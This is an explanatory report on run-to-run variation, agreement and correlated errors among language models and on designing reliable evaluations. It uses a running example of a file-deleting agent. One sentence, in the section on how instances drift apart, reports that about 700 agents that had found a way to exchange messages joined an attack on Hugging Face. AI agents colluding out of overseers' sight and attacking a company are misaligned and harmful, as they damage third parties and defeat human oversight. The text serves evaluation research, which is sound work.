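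Instances with similar total scores can still disagree on many individual prompts. On the 100 ambiguous prompts, the totals of two instances typically differ by about 5, but the instances disagree on about 24 prompts. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a coding agent run five times in the same configuration. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. The researchers chose a mid-range model because it was likely to vary.

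### Runs as subjects, voters and second opinions

A thousand runs of the folder prompt on one model measure that model's asking rate precisely, but they sample only one model. Suppose a researcher wants the average asking rate of AI models in general, and that the models' rates on this prompt have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.09. The thousand runs estimate that mean with a standard error of 0.30. If the researcher treats them as a thousand separate subjects, the calculated standard error is 0.014, about 20 times too small. One run from each of ten randomly chosen models would give a standard error of 0.14, about half the true standard error of the thousand runs.

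Counting repeated runs as independent can also make a result look less precise than it is. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a typical model, pooling all 495 runs gave an interval about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems in the test, because pooling treated lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

Some systems run several instances and act on the majority's answer. This removes much of the random variation of a single run, but it strengthens whatever tendency the instances share. On the folder prompt, where one instance asks 70% of the time, a majority vote among five instances results in asking 84% of the time, and a vote among eleven does so 92% of the time. On a prompt where one instance asks only 30% of the time, the rates fall to 16% with five instances and 8% with eleven. If asking is the right response there, voting makes the system worse. Voting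 has no effect when all instances give the same answer, as in most cases in the programming test.

A company worried about deletions could instead require three instances to choose deletion independently before the software removes anything. On the folder prompt, this would cut the deletion rate from 30% to 2.7%. On a prompt where a single instance deletes 95% of the time, the rate would still be 86%.

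For the same reason, a second instance is a weak check on the first. Suppose the company asks instances whether the files in a folder are out of date, a question with a right answer. In 10% of folders, misleading file names cause every instance to make the same mistake. In the rest, each instance independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. A single instance is then wrong on 14.5% of folders, and two instances are both wrong on about 10.2%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 2.1%. Adding more instances cannot bring the figure below 10%, but adding a person who opens the files might.

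### A game in which instances should disagree

Users usually want instances to agree, but in some games a predictable player loses. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row earns more if the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column earns more if they don't.

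Row wins k times a base prize if the players choose Top and Left, twice the base prize if they choose Bottom and Right, and the base prize if they mismatch. If Column chooses Left with probability q, Row expects qk + (1 − q) base prizes from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k, so Column chooses Left with that probability in equilibrium. Column's prizes are symmetric, so Row chooses Top half the time in equilibrium, however large k is.

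Foster gave each model the game many times, each in a fresh conversation. Varying the order and letters of the options produced 12 versions of each prompt. Two replies to the same version represent two delegates, or instances that make the same decision for different people. In equilibrium, two delegates playing Row would agree 50% of the time. Two playing Column would agree 62.5% of the time when k is 4, since 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625.

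The table shows how often delegates agreed when k was 4. In the randomizer condition, the models also reasoned, and they could request a random number between 0 and 1. Foster tested immediate answers only on the three models with published weights.

| Model | Row: immediate | Row: reasoning | Row: randomizer | Column: immediate | Column: reasoning | Column: randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
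| Qwen3.8 27B | 60% | 99% | 55% | 54% | 95% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 73% | 82% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 55% | 95% | 50% | 56% | 89% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 97% | 48% | – | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 96% | 53% | – | 57% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 57% | 51% | – | 100% | 93% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Reasoning often raised agreement because it led the models to justify a single action. Foster read a sample of 68 replies. In all 48 from Qwen, Gemma and Haiku, the model worked on the equilibrium probabilities and then justified one choice instead of randomizing. Most of Qwen's sampled Row replies, for example, treated Column's two actions as equally likely and concluded that Top paid more. Instances that repeat this argument from the same prizes will reach the same answer. When a model answers immediately, it gives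 a single letter, and the random draw has more influence if the letters have similar probabilities.

Gemma playing Column was an exception, as its instances agreed less after reasoning. Its immediate answers depended heavily on the order and letters of the options, so instances given the same version tended to agree. Instances can disagree after reasoning when two plausible arguments lead to different conclusions. In some replies, Gemma chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability. In others, it concluded that both actions gave it the same payoff and chose Left because the players' combined payoff was higher.

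The overall share of each choice can hide how predictable the instances are. When k was 2, Gemma, playing Row, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies it gave after reasoning. Foster listed each action first equally often, so Top's share was 50%, as equilibrium requires, but two instances given the same version of the prompt always agreed.

The randomizer worked only if the model used it. Haiku requested a number in nearly every decision, and its Row agreement fell to about half. When k was 4 or 8, Gemma requested one in only 7% of decisions, and its Row agreement stayed above 90%.

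Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning a model's habits. The opponent chose the best response to half of a model's replies and played it against the other half. Without the randomizer, this earned 16 to 56% more than the equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. An opponent that has studied some instances can therefore exploit others it has never played.

Even an explicit instruction to randomize did not work without the tool. When Foster told models to choose one letter with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter after reasoning. Instances of each model therefore agreed every time, whereas following the instruction would have produced agreement in about 56% of pairs. With the tool, all six models came close to the stated probabilities. A company that tells many instances to pick folders at random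 for inspection should therefore supply the random numbers, because the instances may otherwise inspect the same few folders.

### Evidence from another instance's reasoning

Different instances can also reason to different conclusions about the same facts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to 16 prompts about the same case. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. The prompts included requests for probabilities, practical decisions and bets. The inferred belief predicted the most capable models' answers well.

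They then asked whether such a belief belongs to the model or to the instance. In a separate experiment with two older models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, they had each model reason about a case five times without instructing it to give a number. They then sampled five independent probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. Estimates that followed the same reasoning tended to resemble one another, with an ICC typically around 0.5, so about half the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed.

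This 0.5 is not comparable with the 0.43 for the 100 prompts, because it leaves out the differences between cases. If a tester saves time by reusing reasoning, an ICC of 0.5 means that 25 estimates from five pieces of reasoning are about as informative as 8 estimates each with its own reasoning.

Smolin and Wilder also used a model's probability reports to predict its decisions, and vice versa. Evidence from an instance that had reasoned differently about the same case still predicted the answers better than guessing, but evidence from the same reasoning generally predicted them better, sometimes by a wide margin. Part of the success across instances must come from the cases themselves, since any instance can identify some patients as being at higher risk than others. For the folder model, the rate measured in other instances is a useful forecast of what a new instance will do, but the new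 instance's own written reasoning is likely to improve the forecast.

These results are compatible with Foster's. The branching experiment had no condition without reasoning, so it cannot show whether reasoning made the estimates more or less alike overall. In the game, many instances followed the same argument from a few known prizes. A patient's record or a party-game transcript contains many facts, and two instances may weigh them differently. Reasoning could make responses to the folder prompt more or less alike, depending on whether most instances settle on one consideration, such as the risk of losing files.

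### How instances drift apart

Instances of one model can have different response rates when their contexts differ. Suppose one department's system prompt includes an instruction to confirm deletions, and the model asks for confirmation in 98% of runs there but only 40% in another department. If both departments use the model equally often, the company-wide rate is 69%, close to the original 70%. But if one employee from each department types the folder instruction, the two get the same response only about 40% of the time.

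Memory and tools can have similar effects. An instance whose saved notes include "this user dislikes questions" may delete files without asking, while one that can open the files may check which are old. Small differences can also build up over a long task. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents traded in a simulated marketplace, with ten runs per model. Differences between models explained about 65% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model explained the other 35%.

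When an instance can see its earlier choices, its later ones can be more regular than those from independent runs. In another of Foster's experiments, models chose between two letters ten times in a row. They could see their earlier choices and had instructions to choose each letter with probability one half. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would have produced an even split in only about 12. Gemma matched the requested proportion, but an observer could often have predicted its next choice from the previous ones.

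Messages between instances usually increase agreement, because one instance's decision can spread to the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an extreme case in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a way to exchange messages joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Suppose the first of 20 folder instances writes "the 2024 reports are safe to delete" in a shared file and deletes them, and the other 19 read the note and do the same. The 20 deletions may all result from one decision, so the group is a single cluster. To learn how often such groups delete the reports, the tester has to run many separate groups.

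To check whether runs are independent, a tester can divide them into batches of ten, keeping runs that might have influenced one another in the same batch. If the runs are independent and the model asks a question in 70% of them, the number of questions per batch should have a variance of about 2.1. A much smaller variance suggests that instances are balancing their choices against earlier ones, as Gemma did. A much larger variance suggests that they are copying one another, or that something in the set-up changed between batches.

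## Agreement between different models

A company that buys a second model to check the first hopes the two won't make the same mistakes, while a buyer comparing models hopes to find real differences between them. Running each model once is a poor way to check for either. If two models both ask about the old reports in half of their runs, their behaviour is identical, but single runs of the two will disagree half the time.

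### Subtracting each model's disagreement with itself

Suppose model A asks with probability p and model B with probability q. One run of each will disagree if only one of them asks, which has probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the disagreement between the models leaves

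p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The disagreement rate between two models, minus the average of each model's disagreement rate with itself, is the squared difference between their response rates. If the folder model asks in 70% of runs and another model asks in 40%, they disagree 54% of the time. Two runs of the folder model disagree 42% of the time and two runs of the other model disagree 48% of the time, an average of 45%. The difference, 0.54 − 0.45 = 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 gap between their response rates.

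| Asking rates | Disagreement between models | Average disagreement with itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% and 40% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 100% and 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The identical models in the top row have higher raw disagreement than the models in the bottom row, whose rates differ by 30 points. With more than two kinds of response, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared differences between the models' rates for each kind.

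This correction requires at least two runs of each model on every prompt. The tester compares every run of A with every run of B to measure disagreement between the models, and compares each model's runs with one another to measure disagreement within each model. The estimate for a single prompt can be negative by chance, so the tester should average over many prompts. For example, if each model asks once and deletes once in two runs, the estimate is −0.5.

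On the earlier set of 100 ambiguous prompts, two runs of one model disagree on about 24. If a second model is equally variable and the two models disagree on 33, the average squared difference between their rates of asking on each prompt is 0.09, or a gap of about 30 percentage points on a typical prompt. This gap could exist even if both models ask in 70% of runs overall, because one may ask mostly about deletions and the other mostly about emails.

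### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts between values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between models. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write user requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user about to present to a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers generated more than 300,000 distinct scenarios and collected replies from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

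For each value, Claude 4 Opus described seven ways of answering, from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme support (6). A judge model matched each reply to one of the seven. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values, used the larger figure as their measure of disagreement, and treated 1.5 or more as high. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

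The scoring prompt contained one reply from each model, and the paper describes no repeats, so each score reflects both the model's usual behaviour and chance variation in a single run. If one model supported a value (5) in half of its runs and opposed it (1) in the other half, a set of twelve runs from that model alone would reach the 1.5 threshold more than 95% of the time. Most models probably vary less than that, but the data cannot show how many of the 70,000 scenarios would still divide the models if the researchers averaged several runs of each. The scoring prompt also named the model that wrote each reply, which could have biased the judge's scores.

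With tens of thousands of scenarios, one run per scenario is enough for conclusions about averages, because random variation largely cancels out. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and OpenAI models more often expressed efficiency. Run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain such differences.

The study's main aim was to find weak spots in model specifications, the documents that set out how companies want their models to behave. It checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority decided. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five models being checked. All five models' replies failed this check in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where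 they disagreed least.

Zhang and colleagues describe these as cases in which every model violates its own specification. An "ambiguous" label also counted as a failure, though, so in some of them the specification may only have been unclear. Disagreement is a good way to narrow the search for faulty rules, but in about 90% of the high-disagreement scenarios, at least one reply passed.

Run-to-run variation matters less when searching for gaps in a specification than when comparing models. If the specification leaves a question open, each model may answer it both ways, and disagreement between single runs would reveal the gap even if the models gave each answer at the same rate.

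The three judges reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42, and pairs of them agreed on 68 to 77% of replies. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of replies, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36%. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification. The same correction is needed here, but without repeated verdicts there is no way to tell how often each judge would have disagreed with itself.

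### Similar replies and shared mistakes

Other researchers have concluded that models are too much alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 replies to each request from each model and compared them by embedding similarity, where 1 means identical content. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

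These figures are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Replies to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and an advertisement. Jiang and colleagues offer this range as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and notes that the study collected no human replies. It also disputes the study's best-known example, in which the metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, around rivers and weavers. Its re-evaluation found one dominant image and many distinct rarer ones. The paper leaves open whether models are unusually alike.

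A better baseline is how much each model's own replies vary. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to 100 requests of the same kinds. The distance (1 minus the similarity) between replies from the same model averaged 0.20 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.27 across models. Between different models, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.39. Replies from some pairs of models were therefore more alike than replies from a typical single model. But the most distant pair was further apart than the most variable model's own replies, so those two models must differ by more than run-to-run variation.

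*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This excludes agreement that comes from both models knowing the answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

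The random baseline is too low because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. If one wrong option accounts for 70% of the errors on a question and two others account for 15% each, two unrelated models that both err will agree 53.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after adjusting for these factors. This could mean that better models are converging on the same misconceptions. It could also reflect mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

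Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared models with people who had received no instructions. They used 120 web documents on a highlighting site that one of them operates, where readers had marked passages for their own purposes. They asked 18 models to rank each document's sentences by importance and kept the top fifth of each ranking. They measured agreement as the share of chosen sentences that two parties have in common, minus the share expected from the position and length of the sentences alone.

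Agreement was +0.040 between two readers and +0.093 for the median pair of models. It reached +0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, two models from rival companies. In a typical document, where each reader or model chose 14 of 70 sentences, these two models shared 8.7 choices and two readers shared 4.1. Part of this gap arose because the models' choices were their top-ranked sentences, while the readers' were a random selection from the sentences they had marked. Using the readers' selection method for the models lowered the agreement between the two models to +0.122.

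Agreement also rose from +0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to +0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. The 2024 models were mostly open-weight and included no frontier systems, while the 2026 models were mostly closed and half were frontier systems, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe cannot separate recency from size and type.

Newer models may also agree more with one another because each repeats itself more. GPT-4o agreed with a second run of itself at +0.101, and GPT-5.4 at +0.272. If these two models represent their generations, agreement between models rose from about 55% of self-agreement to about 65%, a much smaller increase than in the raw figures. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with other models widened from about 0.045 to 0.094. When each model chooses more consistently, both the similarities and the differences between models are easier to see. This calculation is rough because Nakayashiki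 and Watanabe measured self-agreement for only a few models.

### How models can be alike and still disagree

The evidence for disagreement and the evidence for sameness come from different kinds of test:

| Study | Prompts | What counts as agreement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Requests that set two values against each other | Similar scores for support of a value | Identical scores |
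| Jiang and colleagues | Open-ended requests | Similar content | Replies to unrelated requests |
| Kim and colleagues | Questions with a right answer | The same wrong answer | Random choice among wrong answers |
| Nakayashiki and Watanabe | Choosing important sentences | The same sentences | Two human readers |

The difference in prompts alone could explain much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues wrote requests that forced a choice between values, then focused on those where the replies diverged. Most people who ask for a metaphor or an iPhone case description are not asking a model to choose between values.

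Embedding similarity and the rate of asking also measure different things. Suppose one model asks about the old reports in 95% of runs and another asks in 70%, using nearly the same words. Most pairs of replies would have very similar embeddings, but a worker using the second model would be six times as likely to lose files without warning.

Whether models appear to agree depends on the baseline. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared more than twice as many sentences as two human readers did, but they still differed on 5.3 of their 14 choices.

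### Crossing repeated runs

To find out whether two models share a tendency to make the same errors, researchers have to separate that tendency from chance in single runs and from the effect of plausible wrong answers. Tieman and Markou had each of 38 models answer the questions in ten benchmarks five times. For each question and pair of models, they compared every run of one model with every run of the other, which gives up to 25 pairings.

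Suppose two models each answer a question five times. The first gives the wrong answer B three times, the wrong answer C once and the correct answer once, while the second gives B twice and the correct answer three times. Of the 25 pairings, 3 × 2 = 6 have the same wrong answer and 1 × 3 = 3 are both correct. Tieman and Markou leave out the pairings in which both are correct, so the shared-error rate is 6/22, or 27%. A single run of each model would have given only a match or no match, which is little evidence of how often the models would err together.

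They then estimate how much agreement to expect if the models' errors were unrelated. To allow for tempting wrong answers, they look at the other 36 models and calculate how often two wrong runs on the same question give the same answer. They multiply the average of these rates, h, by the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is:

expected rate = h × pq / (p + q − pq)

Here p and q are the two models' overall error rates. The final score corrects the shared-error rate for this expected agreement, as kappa does. Tieman and Markou grouped the pairs of models by how similar in meaning their replies to the open-ended requests were. The average score was about 0.14 for both the most similar and the least similar pairs. So the kind of similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured did not predict which models would make the same mistakes.

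A different measure, based on how much a file compressor saves by compressing two models' replies together, did somewhat better after adjusting for how often each character occurs. The average score fell from 0.167 for the pairs most alike on this measure to 0.086 for the least alike. The relationship is weak, with a correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It also depends on the character adjustment. Without it, pairs that differed more shared slightly more errors.

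A score above zero does not by itself show that two models share a blind spot, because the formula does not account for some questions being hard for every model. Suppose two unrelated models never err on the same half of the questions and err in 80% of runs on the rest, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. Each has an overall error rate of 40%, so under the formula both should be wrong in 25% of the pairings in which at least one errs. The true figure is 67%, because their errors fall on the same questions. The score would be 0.24, higher than any of the averages above.

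Tieman and Markou note that their score combines how often models err together with how often their wrong answers match. Five runs per question make it possible to separate the two. A researcher could take only the pairings in which both models are wrong and check whether their answers match more often than those of other models that got the same question wrong.

### Why different models might agree

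Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity between models may come from shared training data, contamination by text that other models wrote, and alignment training, but they did not test these explanations. Companies draw on much of the same web text, and some also use distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Most use preference training, which rewards the kinds of replies that human raters or judge models prefer, so models from different companies may learn the same habits.

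Kim and colleagues' results cannot separate these causes, because models from the same company often share all three. Individual pairs can be more informative. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Tempting answers and similar training methods would rarely produce such a close match. The match suggests that one model derives from the other or that both have a common source, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection. An error in the leaderboard's records could also explain it.

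Nakayashiki and Watanabe ruled out some simpler explanations for the agreement between models. Ten pairs of traditional sentence-selection algorithms had a median agreement of about zero, so automatic methods do not necessarily agree with each other. Models from different countries agreed slightly more than models from the same country (+0.095 compared with +0.090), which counts against national differences in training data as an explanation. But a Chinese and an American company may train on many of the same web pages. Nakayashiki and Watanabe had planned to include OLMo-3, whose training data is public, but could not find a service that ran it.

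Two models given the same prompt probably also agree partly because they are pursuing the same goal. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe reworded a model's instruction, the model kept 91% of its usual agreement with itself. It kept only 39% when they asked it to predict what readers would mark, rather than rank sentences by importance. Some of that drop may have come from other changes to the prompt or from the model doing the new task less well.

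To tell the causes apart, researchers would need to change one at a time:

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on separate collections of text, with identical later training | They agree less than models trained on the same text |
| Distillation | One model before and after training on another's replies | It moves towards that model, including its unusual mistakes, more than towards others |
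| Preference training | Two models before and after this stage | They agree more afterwards |

Before preference training, a model tends to continue a text rather than follow an instruction, so the folder prompt might produce more office correspondence instead of a question or a deletion. Researchers comparing models before and after this training would need a format that works for both, such as a transcript in which the assistant's next line is missing.

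### Agreement and correctness

Even on questions with a right answer, agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to err on the same questions, so both are wrong on 12%, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on Helm. Both are then right on 72% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.2%. An answer they agree on is right only 91% of the time, so the risk of error is about four times as high.

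Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared errors as correct. This overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underestimated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

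When models share judgements, the same people can also be rejected repeatedly. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms with the same vacancy each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, but 20 rejections based on similar models are much weaker evidence of that than 20 independent ones.

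Agreement between models on an ambiguous prompt cannot show that their response is right, because more than one response is defensible. Zhang and colleagues describe how every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They argue that the refusals broke a rule in OpenAI's specification about presenting any point on a spectrum of opinion, but recognise that the specification also calls for factual accuracy. The models' agreement does not settle which rule should take priority.

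A company that wants a second model to approve deletions should therefore test how often it approves the first model's mistakes, using folders where people have already decided which files should be deleted. Suppose the first model proposes a wrong deletion in 10% of folders. One candidate for the second model judges 90% of all proposals correctly but approves 60% of the wrong ones, so wrong deletions go ahead in 6% of folders. Another judges 85% correctly but approves 20% of the wrong ones, so wrong deletions go ahead in 2% of folders. The second candidate also blocks legitimate deletions in 13% of folders, compared with 4% for the first candidate, but that may be acceptable if lost files are hard to recover.

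## Dividing a fixed number of runs among prompts, wordings and repeats

A buyer comparing how often several models ask about unclear instructions might afford 500 runs of each model. Those runs could cover 500 prompts once each, 50 prompts ten times each, or 50 prompts in five wordings each, with two runs per wording. The best choice depends on what makes the responses vary and on what the buyer wants to know.

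Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a method for choosing how to divide the runs. It treats a test as a sample from all the tests someone could have run with other prompts, wordings and random draws. The tester estimates how much variance comes from each source, usually in a small pilot, and then calculates how reliable different designs would be.

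### Splitting the variance

Suppose a response scores 1 if the model asks and 0 if it doesn't, and that the scores vary for five reasons:

| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models ask more often than others on average | 0.01 |
| Prompt | Some prompts lead every model to ask more often | 0.02 |
| Model by prompt | A model asks unusually often or rarely on a particular prompt | 0.04 |
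| Wording | A model's rate on a prompt changes with the wording | 0.03 |
| Run | A model responds differently to the same words | 0.12 |

For any one model, the middle three variances add up to 0.09, which is the variance between prompts in the earlier set of 100. To keep the example simple, we assume that each model reacts to rewording in its own way.

Statisticians call the model-by-prompt part an interaction. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They used ten different prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality on every prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first when told it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as 11th on other prompts. The ranks are based on averages of about 100 responses per prompt,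 so chance explains little of this change. Haase and colleagues treat it as a reason not to rely on a single response, but a tester who used only one prompt would miss it however many times they ran that prompt.

### Why a pilot needs repeats

Suppose a tester runs the folder prompt once on each of four models. Three ask a question, and the fourth, which usually asks more than the others, deletes the files. The fourth model may have a lasting tendency to delete on this prompt (an interaction between model and prompt), or it may ask in 90% of runs and have deleted by chance in this one. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that with one yes-or-no response per combination of model and prompt, no statistical method can separate the interaction from chance. In the buyer's example, the tester would see only the sum, 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.19.

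That sum is enough to predict how reliable 500 prompts run once would be, but not whether 50 prompts run ten times would be as reliable. If the whole 0.19 were chance, the two designs would be equally reliable. If it all came from lasting reactions to particular prompts and wordings, repeats would add nothing, and the 50-prompt design would have ten times the error variance of the 500-prompt design.

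Two runs per cell solve the problem. In the buyer's example, two runs of the same model on the same wording disagree 24% of the time, and half of that, 0.12, is the run variance. Two runs on different wordings of a prompt disagree 30% of the time, and half of the six-point increase, 0.03, is the wording variance. Comparing the models across prompts then gives the remaining parts, although in practice the tester would use statistical software to estimate all the parts together. A pilot with 30 prompts, two wordings of each prompt and two runs of each wording would take 120 runs per model.

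Estimates from such a small pilot are rough, but they may be good enough to choose a design. Messing (2026) reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a full study eight times its size.

### Three ways to spend 500 runs

If every model gets the same P prompts, with W wordings of each prompt and R runs of each wording, the reliability of the differences between models is

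reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model by prompt)/P + V(wording)/PW + V(run)/PWR]

This is the intraclass correlation for the models' average scores. It omits the variance due to prompts alone, because a prompt that makes every model ask more often doesn't affect their ranking.

With 50 prompts, one wording and ten runs per prompt, the three error terms are 0.04/50 = 0.0008, 0.03/50 = 0.0006 and 0.12/500 = 0.00024. They add up to 0.00164, so the reliability is 0.01 / 0.01164, or 0.86. The last column of the table shows the reliability if the models are more alike, with a variance between models of 0.001 instead of 0.01.

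| Design | Error variance | Reliability | Reliability if models are more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 1 wording, 10 runs | 0.00164 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 50 prompts, 5 wordings, 2 runs | 0.00116 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 500 prompts, 1 wording, 1 run | 0.00038 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Each design has 500 runs, so run noise contributes 0.00024 in every row. The designs differ only in how much they reduce the other two terms, and using more prompts reduces both. In the first design, even unlimited repeats would raise reliability only to 0.88. If the models are more alike, reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 1,700 prompts run once each.

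Messing tested the same trade-off on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where each estimate can be checked against the answer key. For the same number of calls, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings. Adding only new questions reduced the error until the pool of 200 ran out. At the larger budgets, then adding new wordings roughly halved the remaining error.

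Adding a prompt takes more work than adding a run, though. If ten annotators have to check that each prompt is ambiguous, 500 prompts need 5,000 judgements and 50 prompts need 500. A tester who can't collect that many judgements might use five wordings of each of 50 prompts instead. The wordings also need checking, but they don't require 450 new scenarios. Near-copies of the same scenario would help much less than new scenarios, because they form a cluster and are likely to give similar results.

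### How the question changes the design

The design that ranks models best can be poor for other questions. With 500 prompts run once each, the buyer would learn almost nothing about how often a model deletes files on the folder prompt.

| Question | Sources of error | Good use of 500 runs per model | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model ask on the folder prompt, exactly as worded? | Runs | One wording, 500 runs | Standard error of 2 points |
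| How often does it ask when staff phrase that request in their own way? | Wordings and runs | 50 wordings, 10 runs each | Standard error of 2.5 points |
| How often does it ask about unclear instructions in general? | Prompts, wordings and runs | 500 prompts, one run each | Standard error of 2 points |
| Which models ask most often in general? | Model by prompt, wordings and runs | The same 500 prompts for every model, one run each | Reliability of 0.96 |

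The second row uses the folder prompt's standard deviation of about 10 points between wordings. Running a single wording 500 times would give a standard error of about 10 points for that question, four times as large as with 50 wordings. For the third question, running 50 prompts ten times each would give a standard error of 4.5 points instead of 2.

Reliability is also higher if the buyer cares only about a fixed list of 50 instructions, always worded the same way. Only run noise then counts as error, so the first design's reliability rises from 0.86 to 0.98.

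### Published divisions of variance

Published estimates of the share of variance due to repeated runs range from under 1% to about a third. Much of this difference arises because researchers calculate the share from different totals.

Haase and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times and scored the responses for originality and for fluency, the number of ideas. They then partitioned the variance among individual responses.

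| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model by prompt | 12.07% | about 10.8% |
| Run | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The originality score averages all the ideas in a response, about 48, so some of the random variation between ideas cancels out. Fluency is a single count, which may be one reason its run share is larger. The large prompt share for originality comes mostly from instructions that asked for unusual ideas. Minor rewordings of the basic prompt scored about the same as the original, so the 36.43% does not estimate how much wording matters.

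Haase and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on single responses are statistically unreliable, which is true when each model gets one run on one prompt. On their figures, that design would rank these models with a reliability of 0.64 for originality and 0.54 for fluency. But one run on each of ten such prompts would raise the reliability to 0.95 for originality and 0.92 for fluency, because the models differ so much.

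Repeats seem to matter much less in *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), which ran 12 models, and ten reasoning strategies on a single model, 30 times on six benchmarks. "Repeat effects" accounted for 0.6% of the variance in item scores for the models and 1.2% for the strategies.

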